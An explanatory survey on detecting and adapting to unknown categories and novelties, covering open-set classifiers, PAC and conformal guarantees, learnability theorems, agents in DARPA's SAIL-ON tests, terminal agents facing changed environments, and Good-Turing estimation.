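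In one ImageNet category, the average logit was 8.96 for genuine members and 8.14 for the unlisted pictures that the network most confidently put there, so the two groups are hard to separate by logit. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested five networks on a mixture of listed pictures and unlisted ones from a collection built to avoid overlap with ImageNet. COSTARR judged about 69 to 79 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with about 64 to 73 per cent for the largest logit.

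COSTARR can only use features that the network has learned. If nothing in the training data had wings, the network may have no wing feature to compare. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) concludes that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies distinguished by new features.

### Do vision-language models escape?

If the problem is a lack of features, training a model on a large part of the internet should greatly reduce it. Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures to place images and text in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". To use one as a classifier, someone writes a list of category names, and the program chooses the name closest to the picture. The list can be changed without retraining the model, but the program still chooses only from the names on it.

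*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that giving a vision-language model a finite list of class names reintroduces the closed-world assumption. The model may represent a Onewheel very well, but if the list contains only "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", it will choose one of those.

One experiment tested six models on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Each model labelled every picture twice, once choosing from all 1,000 category names and once with the correct name removed. Without the correct name, any label was wrong, so the model should have rejected the picture.

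With the full list, the models labelled 62 to 79 per cent of the pictures correctly. Miller and colleagues then looked for a confidence threshold that would separate these correct answers from the errors the models made when the right name was missing from the list. When the threshold was low enough to keep 95 per cent of the correct answers, only 46 to 58 per cent of the accepted answers were correct. When it was high enough for 95 per cent of the accepted answers to be correct, it discarded nearly nine-tenths or more of the correct answers.

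The test is harsh because it contains more pictures with the right name missing than correctly labelled ones. If the program had accepted every answer, 38 per cent would have been correct for CLIP, the least accurate model, and 44 per cent for LanguageBind, the most accurate. Accepted answers would be more reliable where unlisted objects are rare. But the lower threshold improved on accepting everything by only about 8 percentage points for CLIP and 14 for LanguageBind, so confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was correct.

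Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more names to the list made the models worse both at labelling listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones, although a list of every possible name would in theory solve the problem. Each new name is another chance of a wrong match. A robot that checks a long list of possible obstacles has a similar problem with false alarms.

Multimodal language models, which take in pictures and reply in text, can give answers outside the list of categories in their instructions. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) measured how often this happened. Every model tested did it most often with pictures that contained none of the listed categories. The study counts these answers as hallucinations, but when the object is not on the list, an answer outside the list may be the only correct one.

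The same study also let models answer freely, then matched each answer to the closest ImageNet category for scoring. One model, LLaVA-OV, identified about 62 per cent of the pictures correctly this way, compared with 43 per cent when it had to choose from a list. Another, InternVL3.5, did better with the list, at 64 per cent compared with 59. Any system that converts a free answer into one of a fixed set of categories still makes a closed-world assumption at that step, even if the model named the object correctly.

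It is also unclear whether the models have the features. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models in *What Remains OOD?* on about 31,000 pictures covering 560 concepts. Newer models were not necessarily better at recognizing the concepts, and a model with a higher overall score could still be worse on some kinds of concept. The test measures whether a model can recognize a concept when given its name, which is easier than noticing that the right name is missing. The uneven results are a reason to be careful with Dietterich's judgement that a foundation model can represent nearly everything people know.

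The unlisted pictures in all these experiments show things that people had already photographed and named. The moon at Thule was likewise familiar to people but missing from the system's categories. A good score on such pictures is evidence that a detector can handle known things missing from a classifier's list, but much weaker evidence that it can handle things nobody has seen. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknowns will turn up.

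## Can a detector of unknown categories come with a guarantee?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's proof rules out a guarantee that assumes nothing about the unknown, but a guarantee with assumptions may still be possible. Most methods don't offer one. In a review of the field, *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions*, Wang (2025) finds that most rely on rules of thumb, such as a confidence threshold that seems to work.

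Choosing a threshold is difficult because a detector can make two kinds of error. To limit false alarms, an engineer can score a collection of known items and set the threshold above 95 per cent of the scores. To limit the number of unknown items the detector misses, the engineer would need the scores of unknown items, and nobody has a labelled collection of those.

### Finding the aliens' scores by subtraction

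In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and colleagues showed how to estimate those scores without any labels. Their main example was the stream insects. They call an input from an unlisted category an "alien".

The method needs two samples. The clean sample contains only items from listed categories. The mixed sample, which might be the contents of some new nets, is unlabeled, and a fraction α (alpha) of its items are aliens. An anomaly detector trained on the clean sample scores every item in both samples, with higher scores for more unusual items.

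Suppose the mixed sample has 1,000 objects and α is 0.1, so it contains 100 aliens and 900 listed insects, but nobody knows which are which. If the threshold is higher than 90 per cent of the scores in the clean sample, about 810 of the 900 listed insects should score below it. If 815 objects in the mixed sample score below it, the other five must be aliens. With this threshold, the detector would miss 5 per cent of aliens and raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of listed insects.

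In general, let F_0(x), F_m(x) and F_a(x) be the shares of listed items, mixed items and aliens that score no higher than x. Then

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α) × F_0(x)) / α

and in the example, (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.05. The algorithm calculates F_a for every score in the two samples. It then picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated share of missed aliens within a target, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

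The calculation works no matter how poor the anomaly detector is. If the detector scored items at random, the algorithm would still catch 95 per cent of aliens, but only by raising an alarm for 95 per cent of everything. A better detector reduces the false alarms.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The counts vary by chance, and the formula magnifies this variation because it divides by α. If 825 objects had scored below the threshold instead of 815, the estimated share of missed aliens would have been 15 per cent instead of 5. An error of one percentage point in the mixed sample becomes an error of ten points for the aliens, and would become 100 points if α were 0.01.

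Liu and colleagues proved how large the samples must be to control this. Let q be the target share of missed aliens, ε (epsilon) an extra allowance for chance, and δ (delta) the acceptable probability of drawing misleading samples. If each sample contains n items and

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the detector will miss no more than a share q + ε of aliens. Guarantees of this form are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

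The last factor comes from the subtraction. Knowing F_m and F_0 to within αε/(2 − α) is enough to keep the error for aliens below ε. When ε is 0.05 and α is 0.1, that is about a quarter of a percentage point. A standard theorem in statistics gives the sample size needed for any accuracy, and halving the permitted error takes four times as much data.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives these sizes:

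| Share of aliens, α | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 2,000 |
| 50% | about 7,900 |
| 10% | about 315,000 |
| 1% | about 35 million |

The first row corresponds to the net in the earlier example, where 800 of 1,000 objects belonged to no listed group, so a stream survey could realistically collect enough data. Rare aliens require far more data. Liu and colleagues note that people may be able to tolerate a lower detection rate when aliens are rare. But if a single missed alien could be a disaster, they see little choice but to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

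### What happened in the experiments

Liu and colleagues first used artificial data with nine measurements per item. For listed items, every measurement averaged 0. Each alien had three or four measurements, picked at random, that averaged 3. They aimed to detect 98 per cent of aliens and averaged the figures over 100 runs.

| Share of aliens | Items in each sample | Aliens detected | False alarms |
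|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 93.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 90.7% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 97.5% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 97.9% | 5.3% |

The method fell well short when the mixed sample contained only a few aliens, as one would expect from the theorem. But the method needed much less data here than the theorem requires. With 10,000 items, 10 per cent of them aliens, 95 of the 100 runs reached a detection rate for which the formula requires about 862,000 items.

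They then took six standard data sets and treated some of the categories in each as aliens, aiming to detect 95 per cent of them. Detection rates came very close to that target on the larger data sets. False alarm rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent, depending on the data set and the share of aliens, and were higher for images. The highest rate was for a set of handwritten digits in which only 1, 3 and 7 were listed, because the anomaly detector did not separate the other digits well from these.

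### What the guarantee assumes

The algorithm needs a value for α, but Liu and colleagues proved that an upper limit is enough, provided that aliens tend to score higher than listed items. An overestimate is therefore safe, but it causes more false alarms. In the insect example, using 0.11 instead of 0.1 raises the estimated share of missed aliens from 5 to about 13 per cent, so the algorithm sets a lower threshold. In the experiments, overestimating α by one percentage point or less increased the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

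An underestimate is dangerous. With an estimate of 0.09, the formula gives a negative number of missed aliens, and the algorithm raises the threshold when it should leave it unchanged.

Dietterich points out in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021) that α can't in general be determined from the two samples. For instance, if half the aliens score exactly as listed insects do, a mixture with 10 per cent aliens produces the same scores as one with 5 per cent aliens, none of which score like listed insects. Under reasonable assumptions, statistical methods can provide a lower limit on α, but the theorem requires an upper one. The upper limit has to come from another source, such as an entomologist who checks part of the mixed sample by hand.

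The second, more restrictive assumption is that future aliens come from the same distribution as the aliens in the mixed sample. Their overall share can change, because a threshold that catches 95 per cent of aliens does so however common they are, but the mix of kinds among them must stay the same. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an insect survey but inappropriate when an adversary chooses the aliens, and they say such cases need some other form of guarantee.

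So the guarantee covers kinds of unknowns that have already begun to appear. A sample of radar echoes from Thule's first week would have included echoes from the moon, and the method might have set a threshold that caught them. But the guarantee would not have covered the electrical noise from vehicles that set off later alarms.

### Learning from known examples alone

Often there is no mixed sample, so a detector has to learn from the listed categories alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when this can succeed. "Out-of-distribution" is their term for inputs from categories missing from the training data.

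They consider a set of possible worlds, each with its own distribution of known inputs and its own distribution of aliens, and a set of classifiers that a learning procedure can choose from. Detection is learnable if one procedure, trained only on known inputs, gets as close as we like to the best classifier in the set as the training data grows. It must do this in every possible world and for any share of aliens.

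A detector trained only on known categories cannot be guaranteed to match the best possible rule if unknown inputs can look like known ones. Suppose an unlisted stonefly looks exactly like a listed one in photographs. If 10 per cent of the insects belong to the unlisted species, the best rule is to accept everything, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent do, the best rule is to reject everything, which is also wrong 10 per cent of the time. A program trained only on the listed species cannot tell which case it faces, however many photographs of them it has, so it has to apply the same rule in both. If it accepts everything, it is wrong 90 per cent of the time in the second case. If it tosses a coin, it is wrong half the time in both.

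Fang and colleagues proved that a partial overlap is enough to cause the same failure, as long as the set of classifiers includes one that never rejects a known input and another that never accepts an alien. As the share of aliens rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the error of any fixed rule follows a straight line on a graph. The lowest achievable error follows a bent line, because the best rule changes along the way, and no straight line can match it throughout. Since some possible worlds have an overlap, no procedure works in all of them. (They suspect there are exceptions when the known categories also overlap with one another.)

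Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even if aliens never look exactly like known inputs, roughly speaking because a set of classifiers with limited flexibility cannot fit every possible boundary between the two.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that flexibility isn't the only problem. Their proof uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, which stands for the alien. The alien is never one of the known numbers, but it can't be identified from any finite list of them. A program that rejects every number it hasn't seen will reject nearly all the known ones, and a program that accepts unseen numbers may accept the alien. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that, for a share α of aliens, no procedure can keep its average error below α(1 − α) in every case where known and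 alien inputs don't overlap. If α is 0.1, that limit is 9 per cent, hardly better than the 10 per cent error from accepting everything.

### Restrictions that make detection learnable

Detection becomes learnable if every alien (an input from an unknown category) is at least a known distance τ from every input from a known category. A program can then accept anything closer than τ to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an alien, because no alien is that close to a training example. At first it also rejects many inputs from known categories, but it rejects fewer as the training examples fill in the space.

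Garov and Chaudhuri examined several such assumptions. They also asked whether anyone can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough, or whether the number depends on unknown facts about the data.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens and known inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the known inputs lie within a region of limited size |
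| They don't overlap, and how common either kind is changes smoothly from place to place | Yes | Only if the known inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the known inputs are spread continuously over a region with no holes or dents | Yes | No |

Fang and colleagues also found that, for common kinds of neural network, and assuming only that known and alien data do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but it is of little practical use because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. They also showed that when there are only finitely many possible distributions of known data, detection is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single classifier is close to the best possible both on the known data and on *every*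 kind of alien that might accompany it.

All these conditions are partly claims about the aliens, so nobody can confirm them by studying known inputs. The minimum distance is plausible for telling photographs of animals from handwritten digits, but much less so for telling an unlisted stonefly from a listed one that it closely resembles. Fang and colleagues say it remains an open question when such similar categories can be detected. In a follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extended the impossibility results to AUROC, the ranking score that most experiments report, and again concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

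The theorems don't contradict the guarantee from Liu and colleagues, because their mixed sample contains information about the aliens. Their guarantee also limits only missed aliens, not the total error. If the aliens look exactly like listed insects, the algorithm can still meet its target by raising an alarm for nearly everything. In a related approach, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) picks out likely aliens from unlabelled data and then trains a detector on them. This too needs data that already contains aliens.

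### Conformal methods

Many recent guarantees use conformal methods, which compare a new item's score with the scores of known items set aside for the purpose. Suppose four of 999 such items score at least as high as the new item. Counting the new item, five of 1,000 score that high, so its p-value is 0.005. A small p-value means a known item would rarely look so unusual.

*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops a version of this method for items that are unusual only in their context. In the basic method, which Bates and colleagues proposed in 2023, the user sets a limit on the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged items that are actually known. With a limit of 10 per cent, at least nine in ten flagged items should be new, on average. The method requires the known items in the test to come from the same distribution as those set aside, but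 it assumes almost nothing about the new items. It doesn't guarantee that it will find any particular number of new items, because a detector that flagged nothing would also stay within the limit.

The number of new items found can be very low. A simulation in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) hid ten new items among 190 known ones and set a false discovery limit of 10 per cent. A conformal method found about 4 per cent of the new items when it had 400 known items for reference, and 34 per cent when it had 2,000. A test that used nearly the same score but relied on a mathematical model of the known data found 34 per cent with 400 reference items and 37 per cent with 2,000. The extra assumption about the known items therefore helped a great deal when reference data was scarce, but both methods still missed more than six in ten of the new items. The paper also remarks that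 a classifier trained on such a mixture would learn little, because so few new items "reveal very little". Liu and colleagues' method has the same difficulty when α is small.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, deal with a different kind of unknown. A conformal classifier gives a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. An ordinary conformal classifier uses only labels from its training data, so if half of all new cases have labels that never appeared there, its sets will miss the right label at least half the time.

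Xie and colleagues add a "joker" that stands for every label not yet seen. Their method tests whether a new item's label could be unseen, and separately whether it could be one already seen. If the first test rules out an unseen label, the method leaves out the joker. If the second rules out the seen labels, it gives only the joker. Otherwise it gives the joker along with seen labels. The first test depends partly on how many labels have appeared exactly once, since a sample with many such labels suggests that more new ones will appear.

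In a test on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer at least 80 per cent of the time. They met this target at every sample size, counting the "joker" label as right when the person was new. An ordinary conformal classifier missed the target when the sample was small and many of the test faces belonged to people it had never seen.

The method assumes that all the items, old and new, come from the same population in random order, so a new face is one that the sample happened to miss. This assumption is weaker than requiring the particular unknowns to have appeared already, but it fails if the population changes, as when a camera is moved to another city. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If only 2 per cent of visitors are new, a system could leave out the joker for every one of them and still meet a target of 90 per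 cent.

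## Can an agent recover when its surroundings change in ways nobody told it about?

An agent, a program that takes actions to reach a goal, often has to carry on when it meets something unfamiliar, while a classifier can reject a strange picture and leave it to a person. If something missing from the agent's model gets in the way, the agent has to find out what has changed and reach its goal another way.

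*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an unmanned underwater vehicle designed to work near the surface in a coastal area. In a new region, unfamiliar kelp may foul its propellers, currents may drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent may degrade its batteries. Langley wanted the vehicle to detect that its knowledge no longer matched its surroundings and revise that knowledge fast enough to continue the mission.

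He called the problem open-world learning. An agent starts with knowledge that works well enough in familiar settings, and then sudden, unannounced changes make it perform worse. From limited experience of the new conditions, it has to work out when the change happened and how to revise its knowledge so that it performs acceptably again. Programs that used reinforcement learning, a method of improving by trial and error, had mastered several games by then, but they needed millions of attempts, far more than a vehicle tangled in kelp would get.

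Langley's proposed agent has four parts, which pursue the goal, monitor whether events match the agent's expectations, look for the cause of any mismatch, and repair the faulty knowledge. If the vehicle keeps veering to the right, for example, the agent might decide whether a cross-current or a misaligned propeller is the more likely cause, then update its steering rules or its model of the propeller. Researchers often summarize this as a cycle of detecting, diagnosing and adapting.

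The closed-world assumption can help an agent detect unexpected changes. An agent that assumes nothing changes except through the actions it knows about predicts that everything else will stay the same, so it can notice when an observation contradicts that prediction. If it left those facts open, it would have no prediction to check. The security robot relied on this assumption when it inferred an intruder from an open door.

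### Novel to whom?

Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* that novelty depends on what an agent has experienced and what it can work out, rather than being a property of things in the world.

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, defines novelty formally. Let K be everything an agent knows, and let ν (nu) describe some aspect of its environment. Then ν is a novelty for that agent if K ⊬ ν, meaning that the agent cannot derive ν from what it knows. Under Reiter's closed-world rule, an agent that cannot derive ν concludes that ν is false. An agent built to handle novelty has to allow that its knowledge may be incomplete.

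Whether a novelty matters also depends on the task. Goel and colleagues call a novelty prohibitive if no plan can succeed until the agent takes it into account, and obstructive if it makes one of the agent's actions fail. A beneficial novelty allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance neither helps nor hurts. Suppose a supplier appears in a game where the agent must make a pogo stick. The supplier might be the only source of an ingredient, might give away finished pogo sticks, or might have nothing to do with the task. The agent can't investigate everything new, since even an unfamiliar arrangement of trees would count.

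### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme on the problem from 2019 to 2023. Its announcement, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. DARPA complained that researchers in earlier experiments had invented the novelties their own systems then had to handle.

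SAIL-ON therefore had ten teams design agents and six others design tests, with a firewall between the two groups, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025). The tests included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a version of Minecraft and image recognition. The teams sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For instance, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return to the board after a delay.

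In each trial, an agent played a series of games, and the evaluators introduced a novelty at some point without telling the agent. A baseline agent with no way of handling novelty also played. One measure is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it. If the baseline won 80 per cent of its games before the change and the agent won 60 per cent afterwards, the agent scores 75 per cent.

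Holder and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that how well an agent coped did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty, because some agents used methods that the change didn't affect. Characterising the novelty didn't help much either. Nobody found a clear way to tell in advance how difficult a novelty would be. The firewall also made it hard for reviewers to check results on novelties that the evaluators kept hidden.

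### An agent that makes pogo sticks

Goel and colleagues' architecture came out of this research and runs in the Minecraft-like test. To make a pogo stick, the agent has to cut wood, mine diamonds and platinum, trade, and collect rubber by fixing a tap to a tree, while a rival competes for the materials.

The agent keeps its facts in a Prolog database, and a conventional planner uses them to choose a sequence of actions. Before each action, the agent checks that the preconditions hold, and afterwards it compares the predicted effects with what it observes. Neural networks can add two further checks, one for unusual images and one for unusual behaviour by other characters. If an action has no effect at all, the agent can try up to five remedies:

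1. Record that the action no longer works, and look for a plan without it.
2. Repeat the action, in case the failure was a fluke.
3. Look for a missing precondition, such as holding a tool.
4. Try other actions on the same object, or the same action on similar objects.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find a new way of getting the intended result.

In one novelty, collecting rubber from the tap stops working, and the agent has to break the tap instead. The agent fixes the tap to a tree and tries to collect. All the preconditions hold, but no rubber appears, so it correctly detects a failure. Remedy 4 could have led it to break the tap, but the designers had switched off remedies 3 and 4 for any action that involves more than one object, because the search would take too long. Collecting involves a tap and a tree, so neither remedy was available. The basic version of the agent, which lacks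 remedy 5, usually gives up.

The agent occasionally succeeds by luck. If the rival cuts down the tree first, the agent finds that its tap is no longer next to a tree and makes a new plan to pick up the tap and move it. It has to break the tap to pick it up, and when it does, rubber unexpectedly appears in its inventory. The agent records this new effect and can use it from then on.

The agent already had the concepts it needed, "break the tap" and "have rubber", but it had no reason to try breaking the tap to get rubber. Fodor's question of when to stop becomes a design decision here about which searches to skip, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice leaves large blind spots.

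Reinforcement learning fills some of these gaps. In another novelty, birch trees appear that yield no rubber, although oaks still do. The version of the agent with remedy 5 learned to destroy every birch, which left the planner with only oaks to choose from. This is harmless in a game that starts afresh each time, but Goel and colleagues warn that where actions are irreversible, such experiments could eliminate every way of reaching the goal.

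They tested several versions of the agent on 288 novelties. The basic version correctly detected the change in 83.3 per cent of trials, which means that it reported a novelty after the change and not before. It made the pogo stick in 64.4 per cent of the games that contained a novelty. The results for some kinds of novelty show how loosely detection and success are connected:

| Kind of novelty | Example | Correctly detected | Goal achieved |
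|---|---|---|---|
| New object | A fence blocks access to trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| New character | A thief steals from the agent | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| Changed relation | Traders appear in different areas | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| Changed environment | Wind alters movement | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| New behaviour by a known character | The rival begins to trade | 61.1% | 94.4% |

Adding reinforcement learning raised the overall success rate to 66.6 per cent, a small gain given that the team ran each version only once. Also adding the behaviour monitor raised detection to 88.7 per cent but lowered success to 61.9 per cent. Goel and colleagues suspect that the agent's experiments changed how other characters behaved, which the monitor then reported as further novelties to explore.

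They also say the agent has a "hard limit". It cannot capture a novelty that its symbols and learned features cannot represent, and it cannot add new kinds of concept.

### Breaking the assumptions behind a successful run

Agents based on language models have much larger vocabularies, but no written list of preconditions that an engineer could inspect. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, therefore looked for the assumptions in what such agents do. They studied terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their automated pipeline uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 at every stage:

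1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes its automatic tests.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, for example that a certain folder is writable. It then proposes changes that would each break one assumption.
3. GPT-5.5 makes a change to the computer and writes an adapted solution, leaving the instructions and the standard for success as they were. The original solution must now fail, and the adapted one must pass.
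4. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without being told about the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show signs of adapting, and none may cheat.

One task was to count the ERROR, WARNING and INFO lines in some log files. In the changed version, the files used a different text encoding, which put an extra zero byte between letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent, in effect applying negation as failure. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8.

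The final test sets contained 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. These are their success rates on two of the sets:

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
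| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks. On TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent. A good score on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model would adapt. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but nearly 13 points lower on the changed ones. The test used an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better.

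### Seeing the evidence and using it

Singh and colleagues also ran the Endless Terminals tasks with instructions that disclosed the change but gave no advice on how to deal with it. This recovered 59 to 82 per cent of the lost performance, depending on the model, and 72 per cent on average. So most of the loss came from not knowing what had changed, and the rest from difficulty coping with it.

The agents had usually seen evidence of the change, though. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5 per cent and to find a way round it in 77.5 per cent, while Grok-4.20 managed only 55.3 and 47.1 per cent. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 41 per cent of its runs, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. (GPT-5.5 also did the labelling, so these figures depend on its judgement of its own runs as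 well as those of its competitors.)

The difference can appear between runs of the same model. In another task, the agent had to start a server, but the changed computer blocked `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log and started the server without `nohup`. In another, it kept trying variations that still used the command and never got the server working.

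Grok-4.20 completed the task 64 per cent of the time when it changed its approach after identifying the cause, compared with 20 per cent when it changed its approach without a diagnosis. This seems to conflict with the lesson from SAIL-ON that characterising a novelty did little to help an agent adapt, but the two programmes measured different things. In SAIL-ON's final phase, agents had to describe a novelty using the agreed hierarchy of types, and knowing that something is a "changed relation" doesn't suggest what to do about it. Singh and colleagues counted a diagnosis only if it was specific enough to guide a response. Some of the gap between Grok-4.20's completion rates may also be because some tasks are easier both to diagnose and to finish.

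Training can improve adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks from Endless Terminals, then tested it on tasks that had not appeared in training. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on the changed ones. When they replaced half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, the rate on changed test tasks reached 29.5 per cent. Having the model also label the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised it to 37.9 per cent.

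### Unknown to the agent, known to the tester

In all these experiments, somebody chose the novelties or wrote the program that did. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, changed the rules of poker and the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma to see how fixed strategies would fare. They state that the experimenter sets the novelties and the agents are kept from knowing them. SAIL-ON hid novelties from the agents' designers too, and DARPA preferred unpredictable generators to long prepared lists, but a generator can vary only what its programmers made variable. Nor were all the novelties hidden from Goel and colleagues, who knew 216 of their 288 while they were developing the agent.

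GPT-5.5 generated every change in the terminal study, so the tests cover only the kinds of obstacle that a language model can already describe. They also exclude any change that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts. An agent in real use may face a problem with no solution and should then stop and ask for help, but these tests cannot show whether it would. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a "bounded form of adaptation", with short tasks and one change at a time.

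The reply is that hidden novelties can still measure a general skill. An exam can test candidates who haven't seen the questions, even though the examiner knows the answers. Many real surprises are also known to somebody, as the moon at Thule was.

The terminal results give this reply some support. On all three test sets, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had success rates on changed tasks that were about 70 per cent or more of their rates on the originals. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was between 61 and 66 per cent, and for the other three models it was always below 50 per cent. If adapting depended only on knowing particular tricks, the pattern would probably have varied more from one set to another.

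However, all three sets came from the same pipeline, and an agent that handles novelties from one source well may do less well with those from another. Goel and colleagues set their image detector's threshold so that 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct on novelties they knew about. On novelties from an outside team, 85 per cent of its alarms were correct.

To judge the risk of failure, an operator also needs to know how often changes happen. An experiment that introduces changes on purpose might show that an agent recovers from three-quarters of them, but it cannot measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

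## How can the chance of something never seen before be estimated?

An operator can use a log of past surprises to estimate how often new kinds occur in ordinary use, without having to name or imagine those kinds. If nearly every entry repeats an earlier one, the next surprise will probably be a repeat too, but if many kinds appear only once, there are probably more new kinds to come.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of all the kinds of event that nobody has observed yet, which is called the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

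### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose a company's cars log 1,000 surprises, and 40 kinds of surprise appear in the log exactly once. Take out one entry and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. It would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 entries out of 1,000. So the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 4 per cent. In general,

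missing mass ≈ K₁ / n

where K₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

The algebra is short. Let p_i be the probability that an observation is of kind i. The chance that n independent observations all miss this kind is (1 − p_i)ⁿ, so the average missing mass, adding up over all kinds, is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ

The chance that kind i appears exactly once is n p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n observations could be the one that finds it and the rest must miss it. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of K₁/n:

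Σ p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the average missing mass after n − 1 observations, and with 1,000 observations, leaving one out makes almost no difference. The estimate doesn't require knowing the probabilities or how many kinds there are.

The 4 per cent is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, so it is a rate per surprise, not per mile. If the cars took 10 million miles to log their 1,000 surprises, they meet a surprise every 10,000 miles on average and a new kind about every 250,000. The estimate also doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are, since the 4 per cent could come from one unseen kind or be spread over a million.

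The result is fairly accurate for a log of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's average squared error, in the worst case, at about 0.61/n. For 1,000 observations, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, and no other method could guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points. A firm guarantee is much looser. According to a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the error will be at most

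1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

with a probability of at least 1 − γ (gamma). For 1,000 surprises and 95 per cent certainty, this comes to 16 points, so the company could be sure only that the missing mass was below about 20 per cent. With 100,000 surprises, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points.

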